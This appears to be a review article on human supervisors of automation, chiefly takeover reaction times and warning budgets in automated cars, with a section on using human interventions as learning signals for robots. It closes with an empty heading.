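# Takeover reaction time and vigilance limits of humans supervising automation

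## The supervisor's task and the terms used to describe it

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person watches it, adjusts it and takes over when something goes wrong. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do power station operators, drivers of cars that steer themselves, and people who oversee robots. Safety depends on the person's ability to notice a failure and act in time. That ability now matters for machine learning too, because some learning systems use the moment a person steps in as evidence of what the person wants.

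### Supervisory control

The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes a manager who gives subordinates general directions, leaves the details to them and receives summaries. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the subordinates. The supervisor's work has five steps: planning what the machine should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

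Someone steering a car by hand makes small corrections all the time, while a supervisor mostly watches and thinks, and acts now and then. How closely the supervisor watches depends partly on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that this trust depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, makes the classic objection to this division of labour. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus watching the automation and taking over if it fails.

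Citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible", so an automatic alarm has to do it, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over, by contrast, is hard because operators lack practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After months of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot, correct too much and set the process oscillating. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator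 who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. Emergencies also tend to call for unusual actions, so they demand more skill than average from an operator whose skill has declined. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so they may need the largest investment in training.

"Impossible" is too strong if it means that people catch nothing, since in the later experiments detection got worse with time on watch but did not vanish. The point about fading skill presumably applies less to drivers who still drive most of their miles by hand. The point about knowing the current situation applies to cars almost unchanged, because a driver who has spent ten minutes looking at a phone may steer well but not know what is in the next lane.

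### Partial and conditional automation

ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to the roles of the driver and the system. Two of them leave a person on call:

- **Partial automation (Level 2).** The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take control at any moment.
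- **Conditional automation (Level 3).** The car does all of the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away. When the car can no longer cope it issues a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control, and it normally keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards.

A takeover occurs whenever the human resumes control, whether or not the car requested it. Even at Level 3, some takeovers happen without a request. The standard gives the example of a burst tyre, which the driver should feel and respond to.

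The levels define what the driver should be doing, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still officially the supervisor. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) proposes an additional description based on what the driver and the automation are doing at a given moment. Under this scheme, a driver who watches the road constantly and one who glances up occasionally are in different driving states, even if they own the same car. Such differences have been measured. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites an experiment by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time under partial automation. Predicting how a takeover will go requires knowing the driver's actual state, which cannot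 be determined from the level alone.

### One takeover from start to finish

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving along a motorway while its driver watches a video. The times below are invented to show how the terms relate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.5 s | A camera fault begins |
| 0 s | The car detects the fault and sounds a takeover request |
| 1 s | The driver's eyes return to the road |
| 2 s | Hands are on the wheel and feet at the pedals |
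| 3 s | The driver makes a first deliberate steering input |
| 8 s | The automation reaches its limit |
| 12 s | Steering is as steady as in ordinary manual driving |

The *takeover time* runs from the request to the first deliberate input, which is 3 seconds here. The *time budget* runs from the request to the point where the automation reaches its limit or a collision occurs, which is 8 seconds. The remaining 5 seconds are the *takeover buffer*. *Stabilisation time* starts at the takeover and ends when control is as steady as in ordinary driving, 9 seconds later. In this example, the driver takes over before the automation reaches its limit but has not yet regained steady control when it does.

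Real takeovers are less orderly than the table. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) models a takeover as three overlapping processes: physical (getting hands and feet into place), visual (looking back at the road and scanning it) and cognitive (working out what is happening and choosing an action). Any of the three can be the slowest. For example, a driver who is eating may decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food. After the first input, the driver repeatedly acts, checks the result and corrects.

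Researchers also disagree about when takeover time ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found that some studies end it when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button to switch to manual driving. Others end it at the first conscious input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. In the example above, that choice alone changes the takeover time from 2 seconds to 3. Liang and colleagues adopted the conscious-input definition and left out studies that used another. They treat the buffer as a margin that the designer chooses in advance and adds to a predicted takeover time. After the event, the same subtraction gives the time the driver actually had left.

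A short takeover time does not guarantee a good takeover. In the simulator study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, the variability of drivers' steering kept changing for several seconds after they resumed control.

### Silent failures

In the timeline, the car detected its own fault, but sometimes a car cannot. A silent failure is one that comes with no warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) lists several causes: the system malfunctions, reaches a limit it was not designed to detect, or misclassifies something on the road. The paper cites a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's automation failed to identify a truck.

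When the automation issues no takeover request, takeover time is measured from the critical event, so it includes the time the person takes to notice a problem, which can be long. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

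Mole and colleagues simulated silent failures in an automated car as it followed a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the experimenters added a constant error to the car's turning, so it began to drift towards the edge of the road. They told drivers to keep the car within the road edges, and drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The experimenters described each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing, which is in effect a time budget. With a budget of 4.7 seconds, a driver who pulled the paddle after 2 seconds would have a buffer of 2.7 seconds. The drift could be gentle or steep, so a 2-second response could be comfortable in one trial and dangerously late in another.

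### Hits and false alarms

A supervisor who has to detect failures can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The counts in this table are again invented, with 10 moments when the automation is failing and 1,000 when it is working normally.

| | Supervisor takes over | Supervisor does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation is failing** | Hit (8) | Miss (2) |
| **Automation is working normally** | False alarm (20) | Correct rejection (980) |

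The hit rate is the share of real failures to which the supervisor responds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal moments at which the supervisor responds, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Only 8 of the 28 takeovers in the table followed a failure, because normal moments far outnumber failures and so even a 2% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits.

A supervisor's performance has to be described by both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Someone who takes over at the slightest doubt will score high on both without being any better at telling failures from normal running. Signal detection theory makes precise this distinction between readiness to take over and ability to recognize failures. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers had to press a button for a vehicle stopped dangerously in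 their lane and ignore vehicles that had stopped safely. Under partial automation, but not in manual driving, false alarms rose over time and drivers got worse at telling dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones.

Sorting takeovers into the four categories takes some judgement. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers took over before the failure had begun in 2.5% of trials, and those look like false alarms. Every trial contained a failure of some size, so the figure is a poor guide to how often drivers would do this on an ordinary road. In about 14% of the remaining trials, the driver had not taken over by the end. Some of those failures were so mild that the car was still safely on the road when the trial stopped, so it would be unfair to count them all as misses. A takeover while the automation is working normally is not necessarily an error either. Lu and colleagues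 separate takeovers that the situation requires from optional ones, where the driver could just as well have left the automation on.

### Interventions as evidence of what people want

Many learning systems choose their actions using a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions that the system tries to maximise. (A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that a good reward function is difficult to write by hand, so researchers often infer one from human behaviour. The method assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, but not always. Given a long record of people's choices, the system adjusts its reward function until those choices come out as likely. One common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers option A to option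 B at exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), where R is the reward and exp the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's reward is one point higher, it is about 73%.

Interventions (the takeovers, corrections and stops that a learning system records) are attractive data for this purpose because someone is often watching the robot anyway. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-OIL* that corrections arise naturally when robots fail around people. Designers interpret interventions in several ways. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) records a takeover as a preference for the human's action over the one the machine would have taken. The survey in *UniIntervene++* (2026) covers a method that gives the machine a negative reward when a takeover begins, and another that treats takeovers both as examples to copy and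 as evidence of how far the human trusts the robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses an emergency stop that an expert triggers when something bad happens, which is about the least a supervisor could provide. Non-intervention can also serve as data. Zhu and colleagues build on earlier work by Spencer and colleagues, whose system penalises the states just before a takeover and favours those in which the supervisor left the machine alone.

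All of these readings depend on the supervisor stepping in at the right moment and for the right reason. The signal can go wrong in four ways, the first of which is that it can come late. When Zhu and colleagues had human experts supervise a driving system as it learned in simulated traffic, the experts sometimes saw a mistake developing and seem to have waited to see whether the system would recover. Sometimes they took control too late to prevent a crash. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw something similar with eight people supervising a simulated robot. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had stopped making progress. The robot's action at the instant of takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, so a system that blamed that action would be mistaken.

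The signal can also be missing. The experts in the traffic simulation failed to react in time on several occasions, and such a lapse looks the same as approval in a record of interventions alone. The signal can also be mistaken, as when a false alarm teaches the system to avoid something harmless. Even after a well-timed takeover, the human may control the system poorly, which makes their actions bad examples to copy. The corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded scored worse than people's demonstrations of the same tasks. However, the study had only eight participants, and the scores came from a reference robot policy that the researchers had trained themselves, so a sensible correction could have scored lower because its style differed from that policy's.

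## How long drivers take to resume control

Drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control of an automated car, but the averages in individual experiments range from under one second to almost twenty. Some of this variation comes from what the drivers were holding. Urgency matters at least as much, because drivers with more time tend to take longer.

### From the alert to the first input

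To resume control, a driver has to perceive the alert, decide what to do, move hands and feet back to the controls, and steer or brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list four points at which experimenters time this process: when the gaze first shifts, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver intervenes. The stages overlap, so the total time is not the sum of their durations.

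Drivers can look back at the road several seconds before they take the wheel. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) tabulate an experiment by Forster and colleagues in which drivers were reading a magazine when they were asked to take over. Their eyes returned to the road after 1.3 to 1.4 seconds, but their hands did not reach the wheel until 5.66 to 7.84 seconds. The road was empty and no hazard was imminent, so the gap of four seconds or more was probably not all arm movement. Some drivers may have been in no hurry to put the magazine down.

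When drivers' hands are occupied, moving seems to be the slowest stage of a takeover. Zhang and colleagues cite one of their own experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the driving position than to perceive and process the takeover request. The difference was greatest when the arms had to move far.

Traffic presumably affects the deciding stage more than the physical one. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to get physically ready hardly varied between traffic situations, perhaps because that part of the response is close to a reflex. They also list an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Since those drivers had nothing to put down, they most likely spent the extra second looking around and choosing what to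 do.

### Where the clock stops

The drivers reading a magazine took 1.4 seconds to look up and more than 5 seconds to hold the wheel, so their response time depends on which action is used as the endpoint. ISO 21959, the international standard that Liang and colleagues cite, ends takeover time when manual driving starts, which could mean either touching the wheel or making a conscious input.

Some researchers who wait for a driver's input use criteria other than the usual thresholds for steering angle and brake travel. According to Zhang and colleagues, one group waited until steering acceleration passed 5 degrees per second squared, and another counted any input on the pedals or the wheel. A sensitive threshold will register a hand settling on the wheel as an input, while a strict one will miss the start of a gentle correction.

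The choice of when to start timing also causes problems. In one experiment the obstacle came into view three seconds before the request, so an attentive driver could take over before timing began. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 publications for presenting the hazard and the request at different moments, which makes it impossible to know which one the driver was responding to.

### The average across 129 studies

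Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants, published between 2000 and 2018. All of the studies involved at least partial automation, with the driver's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

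Each of the 520 figures is an average, so individual drivers varied more than that range suggests. The extremes also come from very different tasks, so they don't measure a single "human takeover time". In one experiment near the bottom of the range, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. At the top, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over about 20 seconds into it.

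The overall mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a study of 20 people the same weight as one of more than 100. It also leaves out drivers who never responded, since they have no takeover time to average. For both reasons, it is more a description of the experiments than an estimate for drivers in general.

The comparisons between conditions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions that differed in one respect within the same study, then averaged the differences across studies.

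| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Taking over for the second time rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration, rather than a visual-only request | −1.41 s for each |
| Having the eyes closed, rather than being alert with no task | +1.19 s |
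| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Traffic, rather than an empty road | +0.49 s |

Each of the last four rows rests on five or fewer studies, so those figures are rough.

Using a handheld device added over four times as much time to the takeover as a hands-free visual task, which fits the idea that drivers with full hands are slowed mainly by the movement needed to take the wheel. Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect on the mean takeover time. They could still be harmful, because a preoccupied driver might take the wheel promptly and then do the wrong thing.

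The 1.41-second advantage of sound or vibration over a visual-only request looks too large to apply everywhere. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds with a visual request and 2.23 seconds with an audible one, a difference of about 0.2 seconds. The advantage probably depends heavily on where the visual signal appears. In the 40-person simulator study by Favaro and colleagues, half the participants reported not seeing the warning icon on the central console, although an alarm sounded at the same time. A driver who misses such an icon and has no alarm will respond very late.

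In comparisons within the same study, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster when they received a request. The simple average across all studies shows the reverse, at 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 seconds without one, but the studies without requests mostly simulated Level 2 cars, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. The within-study difference may still understate the benefit of a warning when the automation fails silently, because experiments without a request have to stage an event for the driver to notice, and a slow drift across the lane is much harder to notice than a stationary car.

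### Practice and anticipation

Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies put the same people through several conditions. Many of the averages therefore include responses from people who had already practised, sometimes only minutes earlier. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for three months is more like a participant on the first trial, and probably slower than the 2.72-second average suggests.

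Participants also know that they are in an experiment about automated driving and that something is likely to happen. Few drivers on an ordinary commute can foresee a takeover request, but participants who could, for example from the weather or because requests came at regular intervals, responded about half a second faster.

### Slow averages and slow individuals

Crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average one. Zhang and colleagues had both the mean and the standard deviation of takeover time for 397 of the conditions, and the correlation between the two was 0.82. Where drivers were slower on average, their times also tended to vary more from one driver to another.

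Anything that raises the mean is therefore likely to delay the slowest drivers more than the average driver. Suppose the standard deviation is 40% of the mean, close to the ratio in several experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times with a long tail on the slow side. If the mean is 2 seconds, one driver in twenty takes longer than about 3.5 seconds. If the mean rises by 2 seconds to 4, that threshold rises by about 3.5 seconds to about 7.

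This works for the slowest twentieth but not for rare cases, because the takeover times of sleeping drivers follow a different distribution from those of drivers putting down their phones. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme values, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot support estimates of crash risk or a general rule for how much warning is safe.

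### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to all 520 averages to separate the effects of different features of the situation. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time by adding up a term for each feature. Adding to the logarithm multiplies the time, so each feature changes the takeover time by a percentage rather than a fixed number of seconds.

Their baseline is a Level 3 car that gives an audible request in an urgent situation. The driver is doing a visual task without holding anything, and no other road users affect the response. The terms are:

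| Feature | Term |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.0620 |
| Level 3 or higher | +0.2850 |
| Audible request | −0.2129 |
| Visual task | +0.0975 |
| High urgency | −0.4658 |
| **Total** | **0.7658** |

The predicted takeover time is exp(0.7658), or about 2.15 seconds.

If the driver is holding a phone, the model adds 0.2310 to the log of the takeover time, which multiplies the 2.15-second baseline by exp(0.2310) ≈ 1.26 and gives 2.71 seconds. If the driver's hands are free but the situation is not urgent, the −0.4658 term is removed, which multiplies the baseline by exp(0.4658) ≈ 1.59 and gives 3.43 seconds. If the driver is holding a phone and the situation is not urgent, the predicted time is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59, or about 4.3 seconds, twice the baseline.

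Adding the two delays in seconds would have given only 4.0 seconds. The model's estimate is higher because the phone adds 0.56 seconds in the urgent case and about 0.9 seconds in the relaxed one. The longer delay is plausible, since a driver who is not worried may well finish typing a word. But the model has no separate term for the combination of a phone and low urgency, so the longer delay follows from using logarithms, and the researchers did not measure it directly.

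The model also leaves a lot of variation between studies unexplained. On the logarithmic scale, the variance between studies that remains after accounting for all the listed features is 0.1357, over three times the variance remaining within studies (0.0375). A study one standard deviation above the average would report times about 45% longer than a typical study with the same features, which is a bigger effect than holding a phone. Zhang and colleagues suggest driving speed, the strength of the alert and the driver's fatigue as possible causes, none of which they could include. Experimenters' instructions could be another. For a particular car, the 4.3-second figure is likely to be off by a second or two.

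### Ability and motivation

In the model, urgency affects takeover time more than any other factor. Drivers take 59% longer to resume control when there is no obstacle ahead. The reason is not obvious, since their nerves and muscles do not slow down by that much.

Zhang and colleagues borrow an explanation from Heikki Summala's review of braking in ordinary driving, which separates a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Summala writes that "it is not always necessary to react as soon as possible". A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors, adjust the seat and get comfortable before taking over. All of this counts towards takeover time, and much of it is sensible.

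The averages by urgency fit this account. Zhang and colleagues sorted the conditions as follows:

| Urgency | Meaning | Number of conditions | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No foreseeable collision, or at least 15 s to respond | 83 | 3.95 s |
| Medium | Possible collision or disturbance to other traffic, or 8 to 15 s to respond | 114 | 3.03 s |
| High | Immediate risk of collision within 8 s, or instructions to react as fast as possible | 295 | 2.25 s |

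In an emergency, takeover time is close to the fastest the driver can manage. When nothing is urgent, it mostly reflects the pace the driver chooses, so a driver who takes 4 seconds may have been able to do it in 2.

Motivation may also explain why age had no consistent effect. Simple reactions slow with age, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference across six studies that compared younger and older groups, some with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70. They suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait, or may be less absorbed in other tasks. Results vary between experiments, though. In one that Liang and colleagues tabulate, where drivers were reading and the situation was not urgent, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group took 3.61.

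Some of the urgency effect could be an artefact. If a collision is 5 seconds away, nobody can record a takeover time of 6 seconds, and a driver who never reacts isn't counted in the average. The average for the most urgent scenarios therefore excludes the slowest responses. This probably cannot explain most of the gap between 2.25 and 3.95 seconds, because many urgent scenarios allow around 7 seconds and drivers typically respond well before that. Experiments that varied the time budget within one study also found slower takeovers when drivers had more time.

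Urgency distorts other comparisons as well. Across the studies, drivers took over faster when they had to choose between braking and steering (2.66 seconds) than when they only had to keep the car in its lane (3.43 seconds). The difference comes from urgency rather than the difficulty of the decision, because experimenters tend to set hard decisions in emergencies. A fast takeover is therefore not necessarily a good sign, since it may only mean that the driver was in trouble.

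### Handovers with no deadline

Of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues could sort by urgency, three-fifths were high-urgency. The share will probably be lower in everyday use, because a Level 3 car that works only on motorways has to hand back control before every exit, which it can detect in advance using its map.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured these routine handovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), describes the experiment in full. Twenty-six people drove a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and an icon prompted them either to resume control or to give it back, so each drive contained about a dozen takeovers. The experimenters told participants to comply only when they felt safe doing so. There was no obstacle or deadline. In one drive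 participants had no other task, and in another they read *National Geographic* whenever the car was in control.

The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds without a magazine and 6.06 seconds when drivers were reading one. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The longest came from a driver without a magazine, while the slowest response during reading took 21.0 seconds. The driver who took 25.7 seconds either missed the request or was waiting for a moment that felt right, since slow reflexes cannot explain such a long delay in someone with nothing else to do. The timing alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

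These drivers took over repeatedly within a single session, so lack of practice does not explain why they were slow. Their times may be longer partly because timing stopped only when they pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console to resume control. Finding and reaching for that button takes longer than turning a steering wheel that is already in front of the driver.

Eriksson then repeated the exercise on real motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S. Their median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 in the simulator, and their times ranged from 1.2 to 15.4 seconds. The physical risk on a real road may make people respond sooner. But the Tesla drivers also had extra training, sat next to a safety driver, and could switch off the automation with the brake, the wheel or a stalk beside it. Eriksson argues that the driving environment accounts for most of the difference,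 though the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other factors.

Eriksson concludes in the thesis that simulators preserve the pattern of takeover times even if they get the absolute values wrong. This conclusion rests partly on a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, which is weaker evidence than it looks because Eriksson sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them. Sorting alone pushes a correlation towards 1. The result suggests that the two distributions have a similar shape, with most responses fairly quick and a long slow tail, but it does not show that a driver who is slow in the simulator is also slow on the road.

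Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues accept that simulator times may not match those in real cars, but they expect the effects to go in the same direction. Using a phone should therefore delay takeover on a real road too, even if the delay is not exactly 1.33 seconds.

### Professional test drivers

The largest set of takeover times from public roads comes from California, where companies testing automated cars must report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves automated mode. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), early annual reports also had to include how long the test driver took to assume manual control.

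Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the California data from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues report that the analysis covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, and that the manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, which is less than half the average in the meta-analysis and a quarter of the median for Eriksson's simulator drivers who had no magazine to read.

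The contrast with the meta-analysis is between different people at least as much as different settings, although Liang and colleagues present it as one between real cars and simulators. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) studied the first year of the California reports in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They describe test drivers who had passed rigorous training and stayed constantly alert. These drivers were not watching videos, and they had instructions to take control as often as they felt necessary. Eriksson's motorway drivers were also in a real car, and their median was still about 3 seconds.

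In Dixit and colleagues' data, the most common response time on urban streets was 0.37 seconds. That leaves hardly any time to decide or move, so many of the drivers presumably already had their hands at the wheel and didn't need to move them back, which is the stage that takes longest for a driver with a phone.

The reported times are also hard to check. The California rule counted the time from when the car alerted the driver to a failure until the driver "assumed manual control". The figures therefore exclude any time spent noticing a failure before an alert, and they do not cover failures that triggered no alert. The rule, as Dixit and colleagues quote it, does not specify how much steering or braking counts as assuming control. The manufacturers measured and reported the times themselves, and several gave only an upper limit such as "less than 1 second". Dixit and colleagues could use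 exact times from only two companies, Google and Mercedes-Benz, with means of 0.83 and 0.84 seconds. Differences between manufacturers in the later data could come from their drivers, cars, roads or timing methods.

Dixit and colleagues expected drivers to take over more slowly as they came to trust the cars, and takeover times did rise as each company accumulated miles. The correlations were 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in takeover times at each company. Trust is only one possible reason for this small trend. The researchers also expect owners of automated cars to be slower than test drivers, because an older braking study found that people responded about 0.27 seconds more slowly in their own cars than in test vehicles.

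The 487 Mercedes-Benz takeovers took 0.84 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds. Since no takeover can last less than zero seconds, a standard deviation that large means some drivers must have taken far longer than average, even though they were trained, watchful professionals.

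## How much warning a driver needs

Taking over uses only part of the time budget, and the driver needs the rest to brake or change lanes. Researchers have recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. They disagree partly because they tested different budgets and judged takeovers by different standards.

### Five seconds against seven

Experimenters usually set the time budget by distance. In a simulator, the car drives itself at a fixed speed while the driver does another task, and the takeover request sounds when an obstacle is a set number of seconds ahead. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres per second, so a 5-second budget puts the obstacle 167 metres away and a 7-second budget 233 metres. Since drivers with more time tend to start responding later, takeover time is a poor guide to whether the budget was long enough. Researchers also look at how hard the driver braked or swerved, how close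 the car came to a collision, and how the driver felt about the takeover.

*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) is the usual reference for a 7-second budget. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car at 120 km/h and gave them a visual task on a screen. They told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. After about 14 minutes, the request sounded as the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal a crash in the lane. Half the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7 seconds away. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no alarm.

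Drivers made their first deliberate input after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter time budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. They therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting, which left about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

The extra time improved some of what drivers did next. With 7 seconds, more of them steered around the crash and fewer braked. With 5 seconds, three drivers were so rushed that they stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers didn't look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

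Peak acceleration, which shows how violently a driver braked or swerved, averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds of warning and 5.7 m/s² with 7 seconds. With groups of 15 and 13 drivers, that difference could easily be chance. The gap between these drivers and the manual drivers, who averaged 2.9 and 1.8 m/s², was much larger.

Lack of time cannot fully explain that gap. Manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead acted after about 1.2 seconds, which left them 3.8 seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers taking over from automation with 7 seconds' warning had 4.1 seconds left and still drove about twice as harshly, presumably because they had to work out what was around them while already steering. The comparison rests on only five manual drivers, but it makes 7 seconds an odd choice as a standard. Gold and colleagues had shown that drivers given 7 seconds performed clearly worse than drivers who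 had never handed over control.

### Why recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds

Liang and colleagues' 2026 review lists eleven studies that recommended a time budget. Nine of them compared several budgets, and six of those nine recommended the longest one they tested. Huang and Pitts tested 4 and 7 seconds and recommended 7, while Dogan and colleagues tested 4 and 8 and recommended 8. The recommendation depends heavily on the longest budget tested, because a study that stops at 7 seconds cannot show that 9 would have been better.

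The 15-second recommendation comes from Wu, Yao and colleagues, in *Effect of Takeover Request Time and Warning Modality on Trust in L3 Automated Driving*, who tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h. Liang and colleagues list the mean takeover times:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
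| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given 15 seconds of warning took over only a second later than drivers given 3, so nearly all of the extra time was left as a buffer after they took control. As the title indicates, Wu and colleagues were studying trust, so their recommendation may reflect how comfortable drivers felt with the system more than how well they controlled the car.

Designers could recommend different time budgets for the same drivers, depending on whether they prioritize comfort or smooth traffic. Liang and colleagues cite two studies that used different standards. Yin and Pan found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Wan and Wu, who wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, tried budgets of up to a minute and settled on 10 seconds.

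The warning a driver needs also depends on the driving situation. In *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, Tanshi and Söffker (2024) describe their earlier experiment, in which drivers had 8 seconds to deal with a stationary car or a motorway exit at 70 or 80 km/h. The drivers delayed responding because the tasks were simple for the time available. In the 2024 study, one group always had 7 seconds, while two other groups had between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the situation and whether it was their first takeover. The three situations were a stationary car at 130 km/h, a motorway exit at 50 km/h, and a right turn at 80 km/h with a pedestrian and a cyclist at the junction. Seven seconds was suitable for two of these situations.

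Tanshi and Söffker conclude that the time budget should cover both the takeover and the manoeuvre that follows. For the first encounter with the stationary car, for example, they allowed 4 seconds to take over and 2 to get clear. The group that also saw pictures showing where the hazard was took longer to take over, so a car that displays such pictures has to allow time for looking at them.

### Takeover time plus a buffer

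Liang and colleagues build their review around a similar sum:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and covers errors in the prediction. Subtracting the takeover time from the recommended budget in ten studies gave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver's first input.

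The 6-second figure is an average of recommendations, so it has the same problems they do. Wu and colleagues' 15-second budget contributes a buffer of nearly 12 seconds, and without it the average falls to about 5.3 seconds. Li and colleagues tested the buffer more directly by setting it at 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within Li and colleagues' limit.

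The review also proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is too short, drivers overreact or crash. A longer one gives them time to look around and control the car smoothly. Beyond some point, safety stops improving because drivers have already done all they can. Overall outcomes then slowly worsen as the handover becomes inefficient and irritating, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

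The curve has good support for short warnings but is more of a conjecture for long ones, because Liang and colleagues drew it without fitting it to data, and their outcome combines safety with comfort and efficiency. A driver who finds a 30-second warning tedious is still safer than one who gets 3 seconds. Tanshi and Söffker saw delayed responses when drivers had 8 seconds, which suggests that long warnings change behaviour but doesn't show that those drivers would have been safer with less time.

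### Fitting the budget to the driver

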